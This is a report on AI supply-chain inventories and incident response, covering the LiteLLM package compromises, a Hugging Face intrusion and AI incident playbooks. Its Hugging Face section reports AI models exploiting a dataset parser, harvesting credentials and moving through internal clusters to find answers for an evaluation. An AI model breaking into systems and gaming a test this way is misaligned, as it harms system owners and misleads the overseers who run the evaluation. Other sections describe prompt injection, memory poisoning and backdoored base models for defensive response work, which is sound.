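Short-lived agents are especially hard to register. Friedman and Leiserson describe agents that a system creates for one task, that act with authority borrowed from a user, and that disappear when the task is done. A weekly scan will miss most of them. It makes more sense to record the template the system creates them from, along with the tools and permissions the template allows.

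The observed list is most useful when compared with the declared one. If the traces include a tool that is missing from the AIBOM, somebody has to find out who added it. The company can probably remove a tool that is in the AIBOM but that nobody has used for months. Better still, the company can put a filter between the assistant and its tool servers that allows only listed tools whose descriptions match the recorded hash. This prevents an unlisted tool from running unnoticed, as long as the assistant can't bypass the filter.

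### Whether a changing list is still a bill of materials

A traditional bill of materials describes a finished product, so people disagree about whether an AIBOM should include what happens while a system runs. Radanliev and colleagues think it must, and they include calls to outside services and agents' decisions. Anchore, which sells SBOM tools, also supports a wider meaning. It draws on an interview with Kate Stewart, the founder of SPDX, to argue that the "S" in SBOM is changing from "software" to "system".

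Friedman and Leiserson think an AIBOM can show what a system is built from but cannot fully capture its state or behaviour at a particular moment. They regard methods for managing run-time risks as promising but too immature to require of everyone.

Suppliers haven't settled where the product ends even for ordinary cloud software, which Friedman gave as a practical reason for caution in a June interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026). A government customer once asked him for an inventory "down to the load balancer", the equipment that spreads requests across servers. The application's owner probably doesn't know which load balancer it uses, and Friedman wondered what the customer would do with the answer. He expects inventories of software, hardware and AI to merge eventually, but thinks separate ones are easier to put into practice now.

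In November, Friedman returned to the subject in a SecurityWeek interview, discussing how AI complicates supply chain visibility and why knowing what is inside software is only a first step. Schleifer (2026) introduces the interview in *Software Transparency Is Changing*.

Another option is for suppliers to let customers query their data instead of sending them a file. OWASP is developing the Transparency Exchange API for this purpose, and Friedman says it will work with both CycloneDX and SPDX. A customer could ask whether a product contains anything from a particular supplier and get an answer based on current data. But the customer would depend on the supplier to answer during an incident, when the supplier may be overwhelmed or offline. Friedman and Leiserson also want users to have the information themselves, without needing a separate query for every new threat.

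The narrower definition seems more workable, provided that the company makes new versions often enough. Each dated AIBOM is then a fixed list that people can sign, compare and search, while individual tool calls stay in the logs. The choice of definition matters most in contracts, because if a contract requires only "an AIBOM", a supplier could comply with one file from the day it built the product. A buyer who needs to know what was running on a given date should specify how often the supplier makes a new version and how long it keeps the old ones.

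## Finding what is affected when a component is compromised

A company needs its dated inventories most when it learns that a component was malicious on a particular day. This happened on March 24, 2026, with LiteLLM, the package the help-desk assistant uses as its gateway. For a few hours, anyone who installed the newest version from PyPI also got a program that stole passwords and access keys.

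### How the attack reached LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. Developers often run it automatically during a build, on machines that also hold the keys for publishing the finished product. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) together give this sequence:

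1. In late February, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in Trivy's build settings and took an access token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, so some access survived.
2. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious Trivy release. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, which runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. The new code searched build machines for credentials.
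3. Between March 20 and 23, the group used stolen credentials to infect dozens of npm packages and several tools from Checkmarx, another security company.
4. LiteLLM's build installed Trivy without pinning it, and so exposed the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On March 24, the attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52.
5. PyPI quarantined the project, which stopped further downloads, and the malicious versions were gone by 16:00 UTC.

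Because the attackers moved the version tags, only trivy-action users who had pinned the exact commit hash could be sure they were still running the old code.

LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 both collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and the settings where programs often keep keys for model providers. The code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a file named `litellm_init.pth`, which Python executes every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM.

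The attack was exposed by a bug that made the malware start a new Python process, which started the malware again, until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch traced the crash to LiteLLM. According to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack*, the package had come in through a plugin for the Cursor code editor, and he had never installed it himself.

### How long the malicious versions were available

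The accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted, and its length affects how far a responder has to search. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

PyPI's figure is the most credible, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. It received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when, according to the shorter accounts, the packages were already gone. The download counts also support PyPI's figure. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole attack. If both counted the same way, about 60% of the downloads came after those 46 minutes.

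PyPI does not say which of the two uploads it measured from, so the quarantine began at either 13:11 or 13:24 UTC. Although LiteLLM gives a shorter estimate, it tells users to check every installation up to 16:00 UTC, and responders should use that limit.

### Four searches

A responder has four questions to answer, and an AIBOM is most useful for the first.

| Question | What an AIBOM shows | Other records needed |
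|---|---|---|
| Which systems use LiteLLM, directly or indirectly? | Most of them, if it includes indirect dependencies | Lock files of projects without an inventory |
| Which builds ran between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC? | Nothing, except the date of the inventory itself | Build logs |
| Which machines installed 1.82.7 or 1.82.8? | Only what was there when somebody made it | Installer logs, package caches, files on each machine |
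| Which secrets could those machines read? | At most, which services the system connects to | Build settings, records of the password store |

**Systems.** This command lists every inventory that mentions LiteLLM, in either SPDX or CycloneDX:

```
grep -l 'pkg:pypi/litellm@' inventories/*.json
```

It leaves out the version because an inventory made before the attack would still list 1.82.6. For this reason, Datadog recommends including 1.82.6 in the search, although that version is harmless.

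Asking developers whether they use LiteLLM is unreliable, because many of them don't know. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on it directly, and 88% of those would have allowed a malicious version to be installed. SOCRadar lists MLflow and the agent framework CrewAI among the packages that could install LiteLLM as a dependency.

A lock file can show that a project was not affected, because it fixes every package to an exact version and hash. If the file predates the attack and nobody regenerated it that day, the build could not have installed the compromised release. The output of `pip freeze` is weaker evidence because, as PyPI points out, it records versions without hashes.

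**Builds.** LiteLLM published two scripts, contributed by users, that search the build logs of GitHub and GitLab for the malicious versions. Anyone who reuses them should fix several problems first:

- They search the current day unless the user changes the date.
- Their default period ends at 12:44 UTC, at least 27 minutes before the quarantine.
- They recognise `litellm-1.82.8` but not `litellm==1.82.8`, which is how the installer uv reports a package. FutureSearch counted 8,901 downloads of 1.82.8 through uv.
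- They skip any log that has expired or that the user has no permission to read, and do not report the gap.

For logs that the company has already downloaded, a one-line search covers both spellings:

```
grep -rE 'litellm(==|-)1\.82\.[78]' build-logs/
```

**Machines.** LiteLLM and FutureSearch both suggest running `pip show litellm` to see the installed version. On a machine with 1.82.8, this is a bad idea. pip is itself a Python program, so the check would start the malware again. The following command looks for the files without starting Python:

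```
find / \( -name 'litellm_init.pth' \
  -o -name 'litellm-1.82.[78].dist-info' \) 2>/dev/null
```

LiteLLM's own file search checks only one Python 3.13 folder, and only for the `.pth` file, which version 1.82.7 doesn't have. Even the wider search can miss an affected machine if somebody has since upgraded the package. The malware also installed a background program at `~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py`, which remains after the package is removed. It contacted `models.litellm.cloud` and `checkmarx.zone`, so network logs may be the only trace of a temporary build machine that no longer exists.

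The last search covers every secret the affected process could read, including passwords it could request from a central store. Datadog treats any machine that installed either compromised version as having exposed all its credentials, and advises against assuming without proof that the malware never ran. Keys that can publish software come first because an attacker can use them to spread further, as happened with the Trivy credentials.

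### The searches at the help-desk company

Suppose the help-desk company's AIBOM for the assistant, dated March 23, lists LiteLLM 1.82.6. The company also keeps local copies of the packages it downloads, to save time. Suppose also that its build logs for March 24 show four installations.

| Start (UTC) | Installation | LiteLLM version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | Test environment, no lock file | 1.82.6 | Clean, because the attack had not started |
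| 11:05 | The assistant's gateway, with an old lock file | 1.82.6 | Clean, because the lock file kept the old version |
| 12:55 | Document index builder, which uses an evaluation package that needs LiteLLM | 1.82.8 | Compromised |
| 14:30 | A developer's laptop, from the company's local copies | 1.82.8 | Compromised |

The AIBOM leads the company to the gateway, which is clean, but misses the index builder because the evaluation package is a build tool and not part of the finished assistant. A team that trusted the 40-minute figure and stopped looking at 11:19 would also have missed the 12:55 build. The laptop got the malware after PyPI's quarantine, so the company has to delete 1.82.8 from its local copies before anyone else installs it.

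The company then lists the secrets on the index builder. They include the hosted model's access key, which the gateway also uses, so the gateway's key is exposed even though the gateway never ran the malware. The builder also had a token for uploading programs to the company's internal registry. An attacker could have used it to replace the gateway, so staff need to check everything uploaded since 12:55. The company also lists the developer's SSH and GitHub keys, which were on the laptop.

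With inventories of its build machines, the company would have found the index builder sooner. It would also have learned whether it used Trivy, which was the more important question for most organisations.

### How many organisations were exposed

SOCRadar puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day. If the malicious versions were available from 10:39 to 13:24, the expected number of downloads in that time is:

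3,400,000 × 165 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 390,000

This estimate covers every version, including the safe ones specified in lock files. It is probably somewhat high, since PyPI's figure of 15 to 20 million installations a week works out to 245,000 to 330,000 for the same period. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version.

The estimate and the 119,000 malicious downloads don't measure the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package dozens of times a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing in a program that never loaded the gateway module.

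In August, the security company CloudSEK tried to count organisations instead. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CloudSEK obtained about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured from build systems, and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. An index assigned each file to an organisation using identifying details in the build settings, and a second program independently identified the owner from the logs. If the two disagreed, CloudSEK withheld the match. If they agreed, it gave the match the lower of their two confidence ratings. A "high" rating required the organisation's own internet domain to appear in the data.

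Such a match is evidence of whose build system the file came from, but it is not evidence that anyone used a stolen password. CloudSEK got the files from confidential sources and would not say whether any of the named organisations disputed its findings, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

The figure is also a poor measure of the LiteLLM attack, although headlines used it that way. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) had data captured before March 24, the day of the attack, when no malicious LiteLLM version yet existed. The first capture came 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. The other 103 organisations first appeared on March 24. LiteLLM could have exposed many more, because the files came from build systems and would miss most laptops and servers.

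A company should therefore start by searching its build logs for Trivy from March 19 onwards, even if CloudSEK's public lookup doesn't list it, because the lookup's data is incomplete.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM published another malicious version, 1.107.0. Responders who reused their conclusions from March would have got several things wrong.

In March, the attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, and neither version had a matching release on GitHub. FutureSearch argued that this would have been prevented by Trusted Publishers, a system in which a project's build service uploads releases with short-lived credentials instead of a permanent token. LiteLLM adopted it afterwards. But in October the attacker controlled LiteLLM's GitHub account, and LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. That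 release would have passed a check for a valid signature or the usual build system.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM's staff accidentally put in a public file in May. They noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, the attacker used the key to obtain a token with full control of the project's repositories. Aqua Security had similarly made the March attack possible by failing to fully replace its credentials.

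LiteLLM's official container images were safe in March but not in October. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that general labels such as `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to malicious images until 14:20 UTC. Because `latest` now points to a different image, an inventory needs to record the image's hash at deployment.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Responders also had little time, because within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could reach.

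### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the registry that supplied the assistant's model. This time users had no bad version number to search for, because the registry itself might have delivered altered files.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data, which let the agent run code on one of the registry's machines. The agent collected credentials there and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services.

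Hugging Face did not know at first whose model had driven the agent. In a later report, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company attributed the attack to a combination of OpenAI models. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve an evaluation called ExploitGym by looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

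During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to search the logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A company that plans to search logs with AI should choose and test such a model before it has an incident.

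Most importantly for users, Hugging Face wrote that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and software packages, which it said it had "verified clean". Dubach makes a similar distinction in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, noting that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder lacked write access. Tampering with public models still seems unlikely, since the agent was after test answers and the company had recovered a detailed log of the agent's actions.

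A user who wanted to check independently needed a record from before July 9. The help-desk company had recorded its model's hash when it first reviewed the file, so it could download the same revision again and compare the hashes. A match would show that the registry was still delivering the original file. The copy already on the company's server was not in doubt, because it predated the attack.

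Someone who first downloaded a model on July 11 had less evidence to check it against. If they downloaded it again a month later and the hash matched, that would rule out only a change that had since been reversed. The publisher's signature, if there was one, would be better evidence, as would a hash from someone who had downloaded the same revision in June. A publisher could also look for commits since July 9 that nobody on its team had made. It could replace its access tokens too, as Hugging Face advised all users to do.

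### Tracing the descendants of a bad model

Suppose a base model turns out to have a hidden harmful behaviour. The company has to find every model derived from it, and most of those have different names and hashes. The search starts with the base model's identifier:

```
grep -l 'pkg:huggingface/example-lab/example-base-8b' inventories/*.json
```

This search finds the help-desk model because its AIBOM lists the base model as an ancestor. Some inventories list only a model's immediate parent, so the company has to repeat the search with the identifier of each derived model it finds until no new ones appear.

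For models without an AIBOM, the company can use Hugging Face, which links a model to others whose metadata names it as their base. Many links will be missing because fewer than a third of models on the registry name a base model. A compressed fine-tune is two links away from the base model, so if each publisher independently had a 30% chance of naming the parent, both links would be present only 9% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because some models have no parent to name, but searching downwards from the base model will still miss many descendants. Tracing upwards from each model the company uses is more reliable.

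A company's source code may refer to models that it rarely loads. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of open-source projects, describes programs that choose one of several interchangeable models, either from a list or depending on certain conditions. A responder should search the code and settings for every model name, including alternatives that were not running at the time of the incident.

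Not every problem passes from parent to child, so the next step depends on what was wrong with the base model.

| Problem in the base model | Effect on its descendants |
|---|---|
| Malicious code in a pickle file | Usually absent, because saving a fine-tuned model creates a new file; the machine that loaded the original may be compromised |
| Malicious chat template | Often present, because people copy templates unchanged |
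| Hidden behaviour in the weights | May survive fine-tuning and compression, so assume it is present until tests suggest otherwise |

The compromised model may also have affected other models through their training data, and the search will find those models only if their inventories record the link.

Affected descendants still need to be fixed once they are found. After the March attack, a LiteLLM user could go back to version 1.82.6 the same day. If a base model's developer releases a corrected version, pinned projects need a manual update, while unpinned projects that use the base model directly get the correction at their next download. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) covers how projects change the models they reuse. For the help-desk assistant, the fine-tuner would have to repeat the training on the corrected model, the uploader would have to compress the result, and the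 company would have to review and install the new file. If the fine-tuner or uploader has lost interest, the company must do that person's work itself or choose another model.

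## What the published incident response playbooks provide

Once the help-desk company has found the machines that installed a malicious LiteLLM release, its staff need to know who may disconnect them, which keys to replace and whom to tell. They can start from the guidance that several organisations have published on responding to AI incidents. Most of it consists of checklists and general principles. The main set of sample playbooks doesn't include one for a malicious package or model file, so the company will have to write its own.

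### What a team gets from each document

The general base is SP 800-61r3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2025 for all kinds of computer systems. The previous edition had a four-stage cycle, from preparing for incidents to learning from them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) explains that the new edition replaces this cycle with six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The functions describe outcomes to aim for, so SP 800-61r3 works better as an outline for a company's plan than as instructions during an attack.

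The AI documents still mostly follow the four older stages, and the Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) even attributes them to the 2025 edition. Using the older stages makes little practical difference, because the same tasks fit under either set of headings.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is the most useful of the AI documents for component problems. It has separate chapters on supply-chain attacks and on attacks against model providers. For a malicious package, OWASP recommends three containment steps:

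- List every version of the package in development and live systems.
- Check whether shared model files could have spread the problem.
- Work out which teams use the package.

These steps fit the LiteLLM attack well, but they omit the most urgent task, which was replacing the credentials that the package could read. A team that relied on this chapter alone could miss that step, although OWASP wrote the guide to complement a company's existing procedures, and a good malware plan would already include it.

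The chapter on model providers would help if the help-desk company's AI provider was breached. The company would replace its access keys, limit or suspend its requests, recheck the answers it received during the breach and ask the provider for a report.

OWASP's advice on finding hidden behaviours in a model is weaker. Several of the six tools it lists date from around 2019, and some were built for models that sort inputs into categories. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for patterns that make a model switch categories, so it doesn't suit a model that writes free text. One of the listed warning signs, "nonlinear models used for linear problems", doesn't help with language models either.

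OWASP also lists ten ordinary response roles and seven more for AI, from machine learning engineer to ethics adviser. A mid-sized company won't have seventeen people for these roles, but one person can fill several. OWASP suggests calling in a core team for every incident and specialists only when needed.

The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is dated October 27, 2025, although one line misprints the year as 2026. Its practical list of what to log includes each prompt and answer, the model's version, the documents retrieved and the tools called. In its chart of duties, an engineer takes a compromised model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision and the lawyers advise.

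The AI Safety Institute's approach book is more conceptual. It covers two properties of an AI system: whether staff can see what it is doing (observability) and whether they can limit the damage (controllability). The help-desk company can disconnect its hosted model but cannot see inside it. The institute warns that this combination leads to excessive countermeasures, such as shutting down a whole service because nobody can find the faulty part. The book helps managers decide what to invest in but leaves detailed procedures to later guides.

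*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents recommendations from a 2024 guidebook by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The best idea for a small company is the short-term containment plan. Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so the company should decide before launch what to do with the system in the meantime. For the assistant, the plan could be as simple as sending every question to a person. Brennen also lists nine topics for a response policy, including who makes decisions, how to reproduce the problem and when to watch an attacker instead of stopping them immediately.

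By early December 2026, OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI had apparently not released newer versions of their documents. Both documents predate the LiteLLM compromises, the intrusion into Hugging Face and the malicious chat templates that Malspark found.

### Whether a poisoned package is an AI incident

The documents differ in how they define an AI incident, and the definition can determine which team a company calls first. Ordinary cybersecurity has a settled definition. In NIST's version, which OWASP quotes, an incident threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or breaks a security policy.

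OWASP defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour "leads to unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". The AI Safety Institute counts behaviour as an incident only if it departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and poses more risk than society or the organisation will tolerate. In-Q-Tel's definition, as Brennen gives it, covers undesirable or unexpected behaviour that causes actual or potential harm to people or property.

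The Coalition for Secure AI lists types of incident instead of giving one definition. Its summary has four groups, none of which covers a compromised package. The main text has five different groups, and one includes attacks on the software libraries an AI system depends on.

The table applies these definitions to three possible incidents at the help-desk company.

| Definition | A LiteLLM release steals keys | A poisoned dataset makes the assistant recommend a fake password page | The assistant invents a leave rule, with no attacker involved |
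|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (any security incident) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OWASP | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Yes, in the main text | Yes | Yes |
| AI Safety Institute | Probably not | Yes | Only if it exceeds the tolerated risk |
| In-Q-Tel | Probably not | Yes | Only if it could cause harm |

It is unclear whether OWASP would count the LiteLLM attack as an AI incident. Its definition depends on the AI system's behaviour, which the attack didn't change, but its examples include security breaches involving AI, and its supply-chain chapter covers malicious packages. In *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's trust and safety team, Kumakaw more clearly separates cybersecurity incidents, such as malware and unauthorised access, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic.

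In-Q-Tel analyzed 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. This supports the broad definitions, since a definition that required an attacker would have excluded almost all of these incidents. Attacks could account for a larger share now, because the sample ends before chatbots became common and a successful hidden attack may never reach the news.

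OWASP also wrote that no authoritative government body had defined an AI incident. The same guide cites the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" and a definition from an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) repeated OWASP's statement in February, a month after the AI Safety Institute published its own definition.

A company shouldn't wait to respond until it has decided whether an incident is an AI incident or an ordinary security incident. The AI Safety Institute points out that many AI incidents first look like ordinary ones. OWASP's warning signs don't always distinguish the two either, because OWASP lists a model file with the wrong hash as a sign of both an AI compromise and an ordinary one. The company's usual security team can start the response and call in someone who knows the model if its behaviour is in question.

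### One sample playbook, step by step

The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for prompt injection is the closest match for the assistant. Prompt injection means putting instructions in text that a model will read, so that it follows them instead of its proper instructions. Suppose an intruder edits a help page to make the assistant send employees to a fake password page. The playbook has these steps:

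1. Detect: a program called Prompt Sanitizer scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's settings for known attack templates.
2. Decide: if the program finds nothing, the playbook ends.
3. Identify the channel: the attack may have come through a user's message, a retrieved document or the agent's settings.
4. Respond: for a message, suspend the session and have a person review it. For a document, apply stricter checks, lower its ranking or remove its content. For altered settings, take the agent offline.
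5. Alert: send the details to the security team.
6. Record: log the incident, then end.

Matching the response to the channel is sensible because the company can remove one bad help page without taking the whole assistant offline. But a scanner that looks for known templates may miss new wording, and the playbook would then end at the second step.

The playbook also ends too early when detection works. It has no step for finding employees who saw the fake link before someone removed the bad page, even though the framework recommends logging the documents used for each answer. It lacks severity criteria, recovery procedures and a communication plan, all of which a playbook should include according to the framework's summary.

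### Testing the six playbooks

The Coalition for Secure AI wrote its samples in CACAO, a format that lets organisations share playbooks and lets software run them. The specification, *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* from the standards body OASIS, describes a playbook as a set of linked steps. An action step contains commands, which can be code for a machine or instructions for a person, and names the agent that must carry them out. The agent can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

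The specification keeps playbook types on an open list, to which authors may add a value only if no similar value is available. Step types are on a closed list, which authors may not extend.

The table compares the samples with some of the specification's requirements.

| Requirement in CACAO 2.0 | Training-data poisoning playbook | Other five playbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Format version stated | Yes | **No** |
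| Playbook type from the open list | Yes, `detection` | No, `incident-response`, though additions are allowed |
| Step types from the closed list | Yes | **No**, they use `decision` |
| Commands in every action step | Yes | **No** |
| Agent named in every action step | **No** | **No** |
| Standard link to the next step | Yes, `on_completion` | **No**, they use `next_step` |
| Times given to the millisecond | Yes | **No** |

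None of the six playbooks is valid CACAO. The unusual playbook type is a minor issue, but `decision` is an error because CACAO has no such step type. The correct type is `if-condition`, or `switch-condition` when there are several possible answers. The framework's list of step types shortens these names to `if` and `switch`, so copying from it won't fix the problem.

According to COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*, the documentation for a program that runs CACAO playbooks, the program finds the next step through `on_completion`, or through `on_success` and `on_failure`. It therefore can't find the next step in a playbook that uses only `next_step`.

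The training-data playbook needs the fewest corrections. It needs a named agent for each action, the standard command type `jupyter` instead of `jupyter-nb`, and a link between one of its listed activities and a step. These changes would bring it much closer to valid, but its main step runs `detect_data_anomalies.ipynb`, a notebook the framework doesn't supply. No step passes the playbook's anomaly threshold of 0.85 to that notebook.

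Other samples name a Memory Drift Detector and a Tag Anomaly Detector but don't include either. The names describe what the detectors should do, but finding or building them is the hard part.

The five less complete playbooks all give April 30, 2024, as their creation date. One of them responds to MINJA, a method of planting false memories in an agent, which researchers didn't publish until March 2025. The date must be wrong, which is another sign that the samples were barely checked.

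In its announcement, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) called the playbooks "immediately usable by security operations teams" and said that each one includes triage criteria, containment steps and recovery procedures. However, the training-data playbook ends after a person reviews the scan results. OASIS, by contrast, says that most shared playbooks need changes before another organisation can use them, and that some authors deliberately keep theirs general. The samples are still useful as outlines for people to read, but a company shouldn't expect to load them into its security software.

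### A valid playbook for a malicious package

None of the samples covers the LiteLLM attack, but a basic playbook in the correct format is short. This one, which has invented IDs, uses only manual commands, so it needs no special detector.

```json
{
  "type": "playbook",
  "spec_version": "cacao-2.0",
  "id": "playbook--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000001",
  "name": "Malicious package release",
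  "playbook_types": ["investigation", "mitigation"],
  "playbook_activities": [
    "identify-indicators", "scan-system", "eliminate-risk"
  ],
  "created_by": "identity--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000002",
  "created": "2026-12-04T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-04T09:00:00.000Z",
  "playbook_variables": {
    "__found__": { "type": "string", "value": "unknown" }
  },
  "workflow_start": "start--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000003",
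  "workflow": {
    "start--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000003": {
      "type": "start",
      "on_completion": "action--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000004"
    },
    "action--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000004": {
      "type": "action",
      "agent": "individual--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000009",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "playbook_activity": "identify-indicators",
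          "command": "List the bad versions, files and network addresses."
        },
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "playbook_activity": "scan-system",
          "command": "Search inventories, build logs and machines. Set __found__ to yes, no or unknown."
        }
      ],
      "out_args": ["__found__"],
      "on_completion": "if-condition--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000005"
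    },
    "if-condition--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000005": {
      "type": "if-condition",
      "condition": "__found__:value != 'no'",
      "on_true": "action--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000006",
      "on_completion": "end--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000008"
    },
    "action--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000006": {
      "type": "action",
      "agent": "individual--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000009",
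      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk",
          "command": "Save the logs, disconnect the machines and replace every credential they could read."
        }
      ],
      "on_completion": "end--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000007"
    },
    "end--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000007": { "type": "end" },
    "end--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000008": { "type": "end" }
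  },
  "agent_definitions": {
    "individual--a0000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000009": {
      "type": "individual",
      "name": "On-call security engineer"
    }
  }
}
```

Under the condition, "unknown" counts as "yes", so if a build log has expired and nobody can tell whether a machine installed the bad release, the engineer still replaces that machine's credentials.

CACAO mainly helps a small company by requiring the playbook's author to name someone for every action. If nobody plans to automate the steps or share them with other organisations, printed instructions would work just as well, and they would remain available if an attack took down the network.

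### The case studies behind the framework

The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook includes five case studies. Four summarise research papers in which the researchers carried out the attacks themselves, and the fifth describes the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One.

| Case study | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the Prompt Wall | Hidden instructions biased ChatGPT's reviews and recommendations | Research |
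| MINJA | Ordinary queries planted false records in an agent's memory | Research |
| Poison-RAG | Altered tags changed which products a system recommended | Research |
| AGENTPOISON | Planted records and trigger words steered an agent's actions | Research |
| Capital One | An intruder stole data on more than 106 million people | Real breach |

The research attacks are worth preparing for. AGENTPOISON's planted records, for example, produced the attacker's intended result at least 63% of the time across three agents, while accuracy on normal questions fell by no more than 1%. But the framework lists examples from all four papers under "Real World Cases", although some are only scenarios, such as a competitor tagging rival products to push them down a shop's rankings. The examples show what an attacker could do, but not how a company detected or recovered from such an attack.

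The Capital One breach was real, but the framework's account of it doesn't involve an AI system. The intruder exploited a badly configured firewall, obtained temporary cloud credentials and copied the bank's files. The steps in the matching playbook are good advice for almost any cloud system: isolating the server, revoking the keys, reviewing permissions, checking the access logs and notifying regulators and customers.

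### How many companies have tested a plan

Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026) provides the best available figures on preparation. The accounting and advisory firm surveyed 950 senior business leaders. Nearly three quarters of organisations were testing or using autonomous AI, but Grant Thornton found that only one in five had tested a response plan for AI failures. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* gives the full breakdown:

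| State of the AI incident playbook | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Tested | About 20% |
| Written but not tested | 48% |
| In development | 29% |
| None | 3% |

About 68% therefore had a written playbook, and fewer than a third of those had tested it. Seven percent of manufacturers had a tested plan, the lowest share of any industry (Grant Thornton, 2026).

If the respondents were a random sample, the one-in-five figure would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The executives' definition of a test is a bigger source of uncertainty, since it could range from a full simulation to a short meeting. The survey also asked about AI failures in general, so the share that had practised for a malicious package or model is probably smaller. Grant Thornton sells advice on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies are unprepared.

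Published exercises rarely concern the supply chain. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system. In the example Brennen describes, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes while officials are using it to assess a politically explosive video. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and technical drills that measure response times, but publishes no results.

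Apparently nobody has published a trial comparing teams with and without an AI playbook. Grant Thornton says failing to adapt playbooks for AI slows response, but its survey can't establish this, because companies that test their plans probably differ from the others in many ways.

Even a small trial could provide useful evidence. Suppose researchers randomly gave five of ten teams a playbook, staged the same malicious LiteLLM release for all of them, and measured how long each team took to find the affected machines. If the playbook made no difference, the chance that its five users would take the top five places is:

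p = 1 ÷ C(10, 5) = 1 ÷ 252 ≈ 0.4%

The researchers should also count the exposed credentials each team missed, since a team that searches quickly but overlooks the index builder has not succeeded.

### Separate playbooks or a few additions

In its announcement, the Coalition for Secure AI argues that AI incidents need their own playbooks. It contrasts a normal breach, in which staff isolate a machine, fix the flaw and restore a backup, with an attack in which someone asks a chatbot the right questions and there may be no broken software to fix. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position and describes AI systems as unlike anything else.

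The AI Safety Institute gives two more specific reasons. A model's answers vary, so staff may be unable to reproduce a fault or find its cause. And if the model or its connections have changed since someone wrote the plan, a fixed response may shut down more than necessary.

Others think a general plan with a few additions is enough. The response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes this approach in *Methodology for incident response on Gen-AI workloads*, which advises responders to still follow the company's general security guide and then consider seven elements specific to generative AI.

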